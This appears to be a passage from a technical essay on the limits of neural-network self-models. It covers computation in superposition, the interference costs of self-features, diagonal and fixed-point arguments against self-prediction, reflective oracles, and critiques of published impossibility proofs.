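Adler and Shavit studied networks that compute many such ANDs in parallel, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. They consider a fixed architecture whose weights determine which pairs it combines and in which order it lists the results. The architecture must be able to carry out every task of this kind, given the right weights. Their lower bound comes from counting. If two tasks differ, they need different weights, so the weights must contain at least as many bits as it takes to say which task the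 network performs. For $d'$ outputs, that is on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits. A network with a constant number of $m \times m$ weight matrices, and a constant number of bits per weight, has only on the order of $m^2$ bits. It can therefore compute at most on the order of

$$\frac{m^2}{\log m}$$

features. The bound holds for any activation function, and a version of it holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as the fraction is below one half.

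Computing features takes exponentially more width than representing them. With a fixed number active, representing $d'$ features takes a width that grows only as $\log d'$, while computing them takes a width of at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. Adler and Shavit also built networks that nearly reach this limit without errors, but only for inputs with at most two active features. The resources their construction needs grow exponentially with the number of active features, so here too the main constraint is how many are active at once.

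The counting argument implies that specifying a monitor for one pair out of a million features takes roughly 39 bits. At the memorisation rate of 3.6 bits per weight, the 218 million weights in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B hold about 785 million bits, enough to specify about 20 million arbitrary monitors if the layer does nothing else. That is hundreds of times fewer than the 10 billion directions available at an overlap of 0.15. The weights used for monitors are also part of the network, so a complete self-model would have to describe them too.

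The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family, not to one specialised function, which may have a very short description. Anything computed by a uniform rule, such as the total activity of a layer or whether any two heads conflict, does not need 39 bits for each pair it covers.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that uses a uniform rule to compute the AND of every pair of $d$ input features, about $d^2/2$ outputs, in one layer. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of $-1$, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. A readout estimates whether features A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other active features can also make these neurons fire, but this is rare when few features are active, so the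 average is nearly right.

Computing an output for every pair of $d$ inputs takes a width that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ if the inputs are already in superposition, and only as a power of $\log d$ if each input has its own coordinate. Both widths are far below the counting bound for $d^2/2$ outputs. They don't contradict the bound, because "all pairs" is a single task and the weights do not have to specify which pairs to combine. The reduction in width is also less practical than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, and for a million features $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion.

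Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. This complicates the search for self-models with probes, which are readouts a researcher fits to a network's activations. A probe might find "head A is copying and head B is idle" in a layer that never learned to monitor anything. To count as part of a self-model, the feature has to influence what the network does next.

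A monitoring feature may also have to pass through many layers before it affects the output, and small errors can grow on the way. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce these errors, which doubles the depth, but they only sketch the proof for deep networks. Something similar may happen in practice. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models.

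### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. For a while, the best-known trained network that seemed to have found them came from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The network had 50 neurons and had to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, few of them active at once. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. However, the paper suggested that the solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

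The caution was justified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that a detail of the architecture had changed the task. The network passed its inputs through a fixed random embedding and added them back at the end, which was mathematically the same as training a plain layer to output

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

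where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing term also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. At small scales, the advantage grew with the size of $M$. They could not fully explain what the network was doing, but it was apparently exploiting the mixing and not computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

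In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the measure of error. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the critique.) Under the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring a function adds much more to the loss.

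The trained network assigned each input a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the codes determined the output, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values that one input produced onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the output switched to the second input. The codes resemble the random subsets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, although this task involves continuous values and a single layer. The outputs were also systematically too small, because shrinking them reduces the interference that active inputs cause in the outputs of inactive ones.

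Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with about two active inputs at a time, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models are trained to predict tokens, which is neither of the two objectives in these experiments, so the toy results do not settle how a language model would compute features about itself.

### What self-features cost the rest of the network

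A rich self-model might fit in the stream if most facts about a network's own processing are rarely relevant. Suppose a network has 10,000 self-features, each active on one token in 10,000. On average, one is active at a time. If the task already uses 100 active features, the interference rises only from 0.156 to 0.157. The monitors also need little storage in the weights. At 39 bits each, 10,000 pairwise monitors take up 0.05% of the storage of one Llama layer.

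Rare features are harder to detect reliably, however. With 100 features active and a threshold of one half, a self-feature gives a false alarm on about 7 tokens in 10,000 but is active on only one, so most of its alarms would be false. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces false alarms to fewer than one per hundred genuine signals, but the layer then misses about 5% of the genuine ones. That error rate could be acceptable for a feature such as "these two sources contradict each other". The network could also write important features at greater strength, but this would increase their interference with all the other features.

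A full record of activity is harder to store, because many neurons may be active at once. If 1% of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were active on a token and each had its own direction in the stream, the typical interference would be 1.06 times as large as the signal. Identifying the active neurons would take about 37,000 bits, which is below the vector's nominal limit, so a suitable decoder might still recover them. If 10% were active, the interference would be 3.3 times as large as the signal, and identifying them would take about 215,000 bits, over three times the limit.

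When activity is not sparse at all, superposition with a linear readout gains almost nothing. Shi and colleagues show that if $d$ features vary independently and equally, a linear readout of $m$ dimensions can recover at most a fraction $m/d$ of their total variance. For 458,752 neurons and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.9%, the same fraction the network would get by storing 4,096 of the neurons and ignoring the others.

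One good objection is that real neurons are not independent. If the same thousand neurons often fire together, the network can represent the whole pattern with one feature instead of recording each neuron separately. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the features of a vocabulary occur in a rich enough range of combinations, any vocabulary with even one feature fewer that still describes every input perfectly must use at least twice as many active features on some input. A large vocabulary can therefore keep $k$, the number of active features, small, and superposition is good at providing large vocabularies. But the network has to compute each pattern's feature before using it, so reducing interference this way requires more weights, and the network still can't describe an unusual pattern with only a few features.

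Self-features also make task features harder to read, because interference depends on how many features are active, not on what they represent. Suppose the task uses 100 active features and the network adds 300 more to keep a running description of itself. Interference doubles, from 0.16 to 0.31, for every reading in the stream. With a threshold of one half, the chance that a layer misses an active task feature rises from 0.07% to 5.5%. Training would tend to remove such a description unless it improved the network's predictions enough to offset these added errors.

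Self-features and task features compete for room less than a fixed limit suggests. If some component erases a self-feature after its last use, the feature takes up room only between the layer that writes it and the last layer that needs it. The network can also store it in another token's stream, where the task needs less room, and retrieve it later through attention. Features that are never active together can share the two opposite ends of a direction with almost no interference. Some features also serve both the task and the self-model. A feature for "the answer is uncertain" describes the network's own state, but it also helps predict the next word, which might be "perhaps". It counts only once toward $k$, and training favors keeping it even if the network never reports on itself.

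## Diagonal proofs against complete self-prediction

Take a network with a single input, which is a prediction $P$ of the network's own answer, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Its one output neuron computes $A = 1 - P$. When the input predicts yes, the network answers no, and when the input predicts no, it answers yes. A correct prediction would have to satisfy

$$P = 1 - P,$$

and neither 0 nor 1 does.

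This failure doesn't depend on the network's size. The network has only one weight and one bias, so anyone can understand it completely, and a residual stream of unlimited width would not make the prediction correct. More knowledge doesn't help either. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács imagines a superintelligent predictor that has to press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to show which of two bulbs will be on at noon. A small circuit, the "Negator", detects which button the predictor pressed and turns on the other bulb, so the prediction is wrong even if the predictor knows every law of physics and every detail of the circuit.

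### A table of self-models and its diagonal

A diagonal argument extends this trick from one prediction to a list of predictors. Given any such list, it builds an item that differs from each entry in at least one place.

Let $A$ be a set of self-models, each with its own name, and let a network take these names as inputs. Write $s(a,b)$ for the answer that self-model $a$ predicts the network will give to the input $b$. The values form a table with one row for each self-model and one column for each input. Let $B$ be the set of possible answers, and let $f$ be a function from $B$ to $B$ with no fixed point, so that $f(y) \neq y$ for every $y$. If the answers are yes and no, $f$ swaps them. Now define

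$$d(a) = f(s(a,a)).$$

A network that behaves like $d$ looks up what self-model $a$ predicts for the input $a$ and gives a different answer.

The theorem is that $d$ is not a row of the table. Suppose it were the row of some self-model $c$, so that $d(b) = s(c,b)$ for every $b$. Setting $b = c$ gives

$$s(c,c) = d(c) = f(s(c,c)),$$

which makes $s(c,c)$ a fixed point of $f$. But $f$ has none.

Georg Cantor used this argument in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. In 1969 William Lawvere generalised it in category theory and stated it in contrapositive form: if the rows of some table include every function from $A$ to $B$, then every function from $B$ to $B$ has a fixed point. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates Lawvere's result using only sets and functions, and shows that Gödel's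 first incompleteness theorem and several classical paradoxes follow the same scheme.

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, has applied the theorem to AI. In *Representational Incompleteness*, he reports a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and stresses that it makes no assumptions about computability or size. In a companion essay, *Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem*, he concludes that no amount of scaling can remove the gap. A larger table has a new diagonal, and the function built from that diagonal is again missing from the table.

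The theorem is correct, and its proof is so short that the machine check adds little. Spivack's claim that it is strictly more general than Lawvere's theorem is doubtful. He says Lawvere proved that, in any cartesian closed category, if an object has a point, then every map from that object to itself has a fixed point. This is false for sets and functions, which form such a category, because the function that swaps yes and no has no fixed point. He leaves out Lawvere's main hypothesis, that the table contains every function. With that hypothesis restored, Spivack's theorem is essentially Lawvere's in the form that Yanofsky gave it.

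### How much the theorem rules out

Suppose each of a million self-models predicts that the network will answer no to the self-model's own name and yes to every other input. Every entry on the diagonal is then no, so $d$ is yes everywhere. Each self-model is right about 999,999 inputs and wrong about one. Always answering yes is about as simple as a behaviour can be, yet by the theorem it is missing from the table.

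Someone could add that behaviour to the table as a new self-model. The network would then also have to respond to the new self-model's name, and it would answer no, so the new self-model would be wrong about that one input. Spivack's gap survives scaling in this sense. The theorem guarantees at least one error for each self-model, but one error can become a smaller share of the inputs as the table grows.

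The theorem also applies only to a network that behaves like $d$. For any table of self-models, there could be such a network that none of them predicts perfectly, but the theorem does not show that a given language model is one. It also does not rule out a complete description of a network's weights, because the weights stay the same when the network reads about them. A complete self-description is not contradictory, since some programs contain their own full source code.

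### Whether the prediction reaches the network

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, identify two conditions for the paradox: the prediction reaches the system before it acts, and the system then does the opposite. If a system's response to a prediction $P$ is $f(P)$, a correct announcement has to solve

$$P = f(P).$$

A private prediction does not have to satisfy this equation. A researcher who knows that the contrarian network will receive the input 0 can write "yes" on paper, keep it hidden, and be right.

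Equations of this kind probably have solutions more often than Rummens and Cuypers expect. They think such equations will generally have no solution, and they treat as exceptional a "fatalist" system that does whatever someone predicts. With $n$ possible answers there are $n^n$ response functions, and $(n-1)^n$ of them have no fixed point. For yes and no, only one of the four functions, the contrarian, has none. The other three are the fatalist and the two that ignore the prediction. As $n$ grows, the share without a fixed point rises toward $1/e$, about 37%. Real systems' response functions aren't drawn at random, but there is no reason to regard solutions as rare.

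A self-model in a network almost by definition meets the announcement condition, that the prediction reaches the system it describes, because the network has to use the self-model. For example, a prediction that layer 10 writes into the residual stream is available to layer 11. The network need not also be contrarian, doing the opposite of what is predicted, but it can become so by accident. Suppose a network has a quick and a slow method for adding numbers, and only the slow method works on a certain sum. An internal monitor predicts whether the final answer will be right, and the network uses the slow method only when the monitor predicts an error. Either prediction is then false for this sum, because predicting an error makes the network use the slow method and get the sum right, while predicting a right answer makes it use the quick method and get the sum wrong.

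Neither prediction can be true here, although the monitor is useful. It can avoid the problem by predicting something the network's reaction does not affect, such as "the quick method would fail on this sum".

### Popper, MacKay, Scriven, and Lewis and Richardson

Philosophers debated these conditions in the 1950s and 1960s to work out whether a deterministic world must be predictable from within. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that it need not be. According to Takács, Popper saw a physical obstacle and a logical one drawn from Gödel's theorem. The physical obstacle concerns how much of itself a predictor can contain and describe, so it is closer to the arguments about size.

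In the logical obstacle that Rummens and Cuypers describe, a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain Gödelian question about the consistency of its own information. They object that a better computer could refuse all mathematical questions and print an error message. This refusal would be easy to predict, so the example does not show that self-prediction must fail.

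Donald MacKay argued that people cannot accept any observer's prediction of their own choices as already settled, and that such a prediction is neither true nor false before the choice is made. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible because it requires a true prediction to hold whether or not the person hears and believes it, even when hearing it would change the person's choice.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that an agent can defeat a prediction even when nobody announces it. His agent has all the predictor's data, repeats the predictor's calculation, and then does something else. Scriven concluded that the data must imply either a false prediction or none, so keeping the prediction secret would not help the predictor. He acknowledged that an agent with $n$ options can falsify at most $n - 1$ different predictions at once, so if one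 person predicts yes and another predicts no, one of them will be right.

In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out that Scriven tacitly assumes the predictor and the agent can both do enough calculation to finish. They named this assumption the Compatibility Premise. But each has to work through the other's calculation. Whenever one calculates more, the other may need to calculate more too, so there may be no amounts of calculation that would let both finish.

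Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, some agent could outcalculate it. Scriven wanted to show that a single agent could defeat every predictor, but that does not follow. Letting the agent and the predictor calculate for as long as they need doesn't help his argument, because neither ever stops unless the Compatibility Premise is true.

This reply applies well to language models, because a researcher can predict a network's output by running an exact copy on the same input, with the same random choices, and keeping the result private. To defy the prediction using Scriven's strategy, the network would have to work out the copy's answer and then reverse it. But the copy does whatever the network does, so it would reverse its answer too, and the two answers would still match.

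Rummens and Cuypers answer Lewis and Richardson by requiring the predictor to commit to a prediction at a definite time before the act, which leaves the agent time to respond. This works when the agent can read the prediction, but Lewis and Richardson had already granted that an announced prediction will fail. Rummens and Cuypers consider the difference between announced and unannounced predictions unimportant, though it matters a great deal for a network. Later layers can read a prediction in the residual stream without duplicating any calculation, so the Compatibility Premise is irrelevant there. The network cannot read the researcher's private copy, so it cannot act to falsify it.

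### Predictions that are probabilities

Now let the prediction be the probability $p$ that the network will answer yes, and let the contrarian network answer yes with probability $1 - p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the network answers yes only 10% of the time, so the prediction is wrong. But if $p$ is 0.5, the network answers yes half the time, so the prediction is right.

Scriven thought that an agent could defeat this kind of prediction just as easily. If the prediction is that the agent will choose an option $r\%$ of the time, the agent can choose it $(100 - r)\%$ of the time. He overlooked that this strategy fails when $r = 50$, because the two percentages are then equal.

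If the network's probability of answering yes, $h(p)$, depends continuously on the prediction $p$ it receives, then it has at least one fixed point, where $h(p) = p$. The difference $h(p) - p$ is at least zero at $p = 0$, because a probability cannot be negative, and at most zero at $p = 1$, because a probability cannot exceed one. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for more than two answers, including when the prediction assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary.

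Herbert Simon used this idea to argue that a pollster can publish an accurate election forecast even if voters react to it. Scriven objected that voters may react abruptly at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but 10% of the electorate will abandon her if a forecast says that she will win. Any forecast above 50% gives her 45%, and any other forecast gives her 55%, so no published forecast can be right. If only 3% of the electorate would abandon her, a forecast of 52% would be right.

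If an experimenter encodes $p$ as the strength of a vector added to a standard transformer's activations, the model responds continuously to $p$, so a correct prediction exists. One may not exist for a mixture-of-experts model, which may switch abruptly between experts as $p$ changes. One may also not exist if the prediction is given as text, such as "37%", because the correct value may fall between two whole percentages. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ times as much as $p$, the best whole percentage is wrong by at most $(L+1)/2$ percentage points. This bound is 1 point for $L = 1$ and 25.5 points for $L = 50$.

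The fixed point at 0.5 is also less informative than a yes-or-no prediction, because it gives the network's probabilities correctly but doesn't show which answer the network will sample. If the contrarian network always gives its more probable answer instead of sampling, its output is again deterministic and discrete, and no correct prediction exists.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, extended this solution to all programs at once, including programs that ask about each other. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers, even answers that no program could compute. Theirs takes a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and answers whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For programs that always finish with an output of 0 or 1, a reflective oracle $O$ satisfies two rules:

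$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1,$$
$$\Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The program $M = 1 - O(M, 0.5)$ queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the result. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$. If $q$ were below 0.5, $M$ would output 1 more than half the time, and the first rule would require $q$ to be 1. If $q$ were above 0.5, the second rule would require $q$ to be 0. The only consistent value is therefore 0.5, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also shows.

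Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for every such program. They applied it to Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly and neither could randomise, the loser would always have had a reason to choose differently. When both consult a reflective oracle, the randomness in its answers makes each player choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The same construction works for other games, and each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

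More than one prediction may be consistent. For example, the program $M = O(M, 0.5)$, which outputs whatever the oracle answers, is consistent with $q$ being 0, 0.5 or 1, and the existence theorem does not determine which of these values holds.

A reflective oracle also makes it possible for a predictor to belong to the class of systems that it predicts. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, averages over all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. The resulting predictor is not itself computable. Giving the programs an ordinary deterministic oracle only moves the problem up a level, because the best predictor for the enlarged class needs a still stronger oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a predictor $\xi$ that avoids this. It belongs to the class $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses that programs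 with a reflective oracle can define, and for every hypothesis $\nu$ in that class and every sequence $\sigma$ of bits,

$$\xi(\sigma) \geq 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(\sigma),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\nu$ in bits. Taking logarithms shows that the total error of $\xi$, measured by log loss, exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $K(\nu)$ bits, however long the sequence is.

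One such hypothesis is a contrarian source that takes each forecast $p$ from $\xi$ and outputs a 1 with probability $1 - p$. If this source generates the bits, the bound implies that the forecasts almost surely approach 0.5, the fixed point where $p = 1 - p$. So the predictor learns the fixed point from experience, even though the source reacts to every forecast.

### Finding the fixed point

No real network contains a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no program can compute one exactly. A program can at best compute one in the limit, meaning that its answer to each question eventually stops changing, but nothing indicates when this has happened.

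A network that predicts its own next answer needs to find only one fixed point, which is much easier but still requires computation. Feeding the response back as the next prediction may never settle. For example, starting from 0.3, the contrarian network gives 0.7, then 0.3 again. Bisection is more reliable. It evaluates $h$ at the middle of an interval, keeps the half that must contain a fixed point, and narrows the range to less than 0.001 in ten evaluations. But each evaluation has to run every layer between the prediction and the answer, and a forward pass runs each layer only once.

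Training could supply a shortcut that avoids repeating the layers. The contrarian network's self-model would only have to output 0.5 every time. If the fixed point varies with the input, the network has to learn a function that approximately solves the equation. Predicting many quantities that affect one another is harder still. Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to find suitable oracle answers for certain finite sets of questions by computing a Nash equilibrium, but nobody knows a fast way to compute one in general.

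### Why a forward pass has no halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping otherwise. Takács considers this theorem the deeper explanation of why self-prediction fails.

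That explanation does not work for a single forward pass. A network with 32 layers finishes after 32 layers, so anyone can find its output by running it. The contrarian network at the start of this section raises no undecidable question, yet it makes every yes-or-no prediction it receives false by giving the opposite answer.

The halting problem is relevant to a model that generates text until it produces a stop token. If the model is as powerful as Schnabel and colleagues' idealised transformer and its text has no length limit, no algorithm, including a self-model inside the model, can decide for every prompt whether generation will stop. Many individual cases may still be easy to decide.

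Actual language models have limited context. Suppose a model always chooses its most probable token and sees only the last $T$ tokens. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its window has at most $V^T$ possible contents, so within about that many steps the model must either stop or return to an earlier window and loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, although for a window the size of Llama 3.1 8B's the bound is around $2^{2.2\text{ million}}$ steps. In practice, the software usually stops generation after a fixed number of tokens, and the computation needed to simulate a long answer limits prediction much sooner than undecidability does.

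### Can a finite system state its own limits?

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, argues more broadly that no finite, consistent system that can encode statements about itself can derive a theorem asserting its own limits. He extends this to neural networks and concludes that if an AI system states such a limit, the statement must have come from its developers or observers.

Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is a counterexample. It meets Buono's condition on expressiveness, and it proves a statement that amounts to "if I am consistent, I cannot prove my Gödel sentence". Its Gödel sentence $G$ is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic does not prove $G$". Writing $\text{Con}$ for the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and $\text{Prov}(G)$ for the statement that it proves $G$, the theorem is

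$$\text{Con} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Prov}(G).$$

Suppose Peano arithmetic proves $G$. A proof is a finite string that arithmetic can check, so Peano arithmetic also proves "$G$ has a proof". But $G$ is equivalent to "$G$ has no proof", so Peano arithmetic proves that too and is inconsistent. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove $G$. Every step concerns finite strings that numbers can encode, so the whole argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic.

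A program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic will eventually print this statement without anyone having to supply it. Some weaker theories with only finitely many axioms also prove the corresponding statement about themselves, so a finite set of rules is not an obstacle.

Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. It can prove that if it is consistent, then it cannot prove $G$, and the statement that it cannot prove $G$ is equivalent to $G$ itself. If it could also prove its consistency, it could therefore prove $G$, which would make it inconsistent. Gödel's theorems show that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove certain truths about itself, so this part of Buono's claim is correct.

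The mistake is the claim that a system would need an infinite hierarchy of self-representations to describe its own limits. The numerical code for statements in Buono's own paper already lets a finite system represent statements about itself without any hierarchy. Applying the argument to language models is also a problem, because Gödel's theorems restrict what a consistent theory can prove, whereas a language model can write sentences, true or false, without proving them. The theorems therefore don't prevent it from correctly stating one of its own limits.

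## Proofs that a part cannot hold the state of the whole

Diagonal arguments apply to systems that act against a prediction. Other proofs depend only on the self-model being part of a larger whole, so they apply even to a system that does nothing with its self-model.

The philosopher Josiah Royce gave the classic example in 1899, describing a perfect map of England drawn on a levelled piece of ground in England. The map has to show everything in England, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end.

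Royce accepted this and used the map to illustrate how an infinite whole can contain an exact image of itself. If lines could be infinitely fine, all the nested maps would fit, because each is a fixed fraction of the size of the one before. The perfect map is impossible only if there is a smallest possible mark. A digital network has such a limit, since each number it stores has finitely many bits.

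*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies the same regress to computers. A computer cannot run an exact, real-time simulation of the room it is in, because the room contains the computer. According to the paper, it can still run a simulation that is simpler or slower than the original. Running the simulation more slowly doesn't by itself help a network with fixed memory, because the simulated state still has to fit in that memory.

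### The size of a self-model that describes itself

Suppose a network stores $S$ numbers outside its self-model and $M$ numbers inside it. Let $r$ be the size of the self-model as a fraction of everything it describes, including itself. Then $M = r(S + M)$, which gives

$$M = \frac{rS}{1-r}.$$

If $S$ is 1,000,000 and $r$ is 1/100, then $M$ is about 10,100. Writing the formula as a sum shows what happens to the regress:

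$$M = rS + r^2S + r^3S + \dots = 10{,}000 + 100 + 1 + \dots$$

The self-model uses 10,000 numbers to describe the rest of the network, 100 to describe those 10,000, and one to describe those 100. The regress stops at that one number because the next level would need a hundredth of a number. Describing itself makes this self-model only about 1% larger.

The self-model grows quickly as it becomes more detailed. At $r = 1/2$ it is as large as the rest of the network, and at $r = 0.99$ it is 99 times as large. At $r = 1$, where it stores one number for every number in the system, the equation becomes $M = S + M$, which has no finite solution. The regress therefore rules out a self-model that explicitly lists every number in the system, but not a compressed one.

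Part of a network can still be a complete model of the whole, if "complete" means that the whole state can be recovered from it. Suppose a network stores a million numbers and an exact copy of them. Anyone who knows that the second million duplicates the first can recover all two million from the copy, even though the copy contains only half of the numbers and no separate description of itself.

### Breuer's theorem

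In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher of science Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes how it applies to quantum measurement, but only the classical version is needed for a digital network.

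The classical case has a short proof. The state of the whole system is a pair $(a, b)$, where $a$ is the observer's state and $b$ is the state of everything else. The observer's conclusion about the system is part of $a$, so it is some function $g(a)$. If the system could be in either $(a, b)$ or $(a, b')$, the observer reaches the same conclusion in both cases and cannot tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

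The proof assumes that the observer is only part of the system and that the rest can change while the observer's state stays the same. A residual vector in a transformer meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the vector is supposed to describe.

Breuer's theorem applies only if two different states of the whole can share the same state of the part. This generally cannot happen when the whole is a language model's activations, the part is the last token's vector, the weights are fixed and the arithmetic is exact. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this vector generally determines the prompt, which in turn determines all the other activations. With rounding, Breuer's theorem does apply to Llama 3.1 8B beyond about 3,860 tokens, because there are then more possible texts than possible vectors and some texts must share a vector.

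Breuer's theorem matters much more for weights. Llama 3.1 8B turns each input token into a vector by looking up one row of a table with about 128,000 rows. A prompt with 1,000 different tokens uses fewer than 1% of these rows. If someone altered a row that the prompt doesn't use, every activation in the forward pass would stay the same. No computation the network performs on that prompt, even one that combined all its activations, could therefore distinguish the altered row from the original.

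The network might have a correct record of the row elsewhere in its weights, because training produced both. But if someone changed only the row, the record would be wrong and the network could not detect the change. So a network cannot detect every possible change to its weights, but it can still have true information about the weights it was trained to have.

### Adding a monitor

One could add a second component to observe the first. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* accepts that a second observer could check whether the first observes perfectly, but points out that the second has the same problem about itself.

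In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) turn this into a general theorem. It applies to components that read some bits and interpret them against a built-in standard, as a person measures length with a metre stick. According to the theorem, such a component cannot use its readings to determine its own size, its own full input-output function, or the input-output function of another component. They conclude that adding a monitoring component can never produce a complete representation of the whole system.

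The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The system is finite.
- The system is separable from its environment, which in classical terms means that each has its own internal state and they are conditionally independent.
- All information between them crosses a boundary that carries far less than either side contains.

A digital network is finite, and it is reasonable to treat it as separate from its surroundings. Its layers also pass information through a residual stream much smaller than the network. The proof's assumptions therefore fit such a network quite well, but parts of the proof are less convincing.

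Fields and colleagues argue that a component reading $m$ bits needs more than $m$ binary parts to process them. For a simple kind of decision tree, the number of parts grows as $m^2 \log_2 m$. They infer that the component has too few bits to count its own parts. But storing a count takes far fewer bits than the number of things counted. If $m$ is 64, the formula gives 24,576 parts, a number that fits in 15 bits. The component cannot inspect all its parts through a single 64-bit reading, but it could store the correct total if it got that number from another source.

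Fields and colleagues say their theorem rules out only self-models that a system builds and tests from its own observations. A system can still learn a useful self-model under supervision from its environment. For example, a language model could learn its number of layers from its training text.

They also derive the classical version from Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of input-output tests can determine what function a black box computes. The box might have hidden memory that changes its behaviour only after the tests end. A forward pass has no such memory, because the same text with the same weights gives the same probabilities. Someone could determine the full function of a network with ten binary inputs by trying all 1,024 combinations. Trying every input to a language model would take far too long, but it is logically possible.

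When Fields and colleagues apply their theorem to neural networks, they correctly point out that a unit's activation is available only to units downstream, and a weight is available only to its own connection. This explains why an ordinary network has no direct access to its weights. But this limit results from how engineers wire networks, and they could build one that takes some of its own weights as inputs.

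An artificial neural network can represent whether it is being trained, contrary to their claim that none can. If the network receives a bit that indicates the mode, a layer that reads the bit can respond one way during training and another way afterwards. They say the bit would have no effect because it is constant within each mode, but its value changes between modes.

### The limited self-awareness proof

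Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, argue that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. They define being aware of something as observing it and having a model that predicts it. They assume that agents have limited computational resources, that every process uses at least some minimum amount of these resources, and that information takes time to travel. They also assume that awareness can lag behind a process by only a limited time, and that a directed graph can represent which processes are aware of which others.

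They first try to prove that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, they say, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on forever, which would require infinite resources.

This works only if being aware of a process requires a separate representation of each of its parts. Their own definition doesn't require that, and they say elsewhere that a model of a process is simpler than the process itself. A program that counts its own steps shows how the chain can end. Suppose it performs 1,000 steps of work and after each one takes another step to add 2 to a counter. The final count is 2,000, exactly the number of steps it took, including the counting steps. The program has correct information about its own monitoring without a second counter to monitor the first.

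Brcic and Yampolskiy then split their main theorem into two cases. In the first, the agent has a process that no other process is aware of, so the agent is unaware of that process and the theorem holds. In the second, every process has another process that is aware of it. Here they treat a connected group of processes as one larger process and use their first result to conclude that the group cannot be aware of itself, so this case has the same flaw as that result. The second case also requires a cycle, because if every process in a finite graph has an observer, moving from each process to its observer must eventually lead back to an earlier process. They leave open whether such cycles can exist. They describe their proof as a sketch, and it seems too incomplete to establish a limit for all agents.

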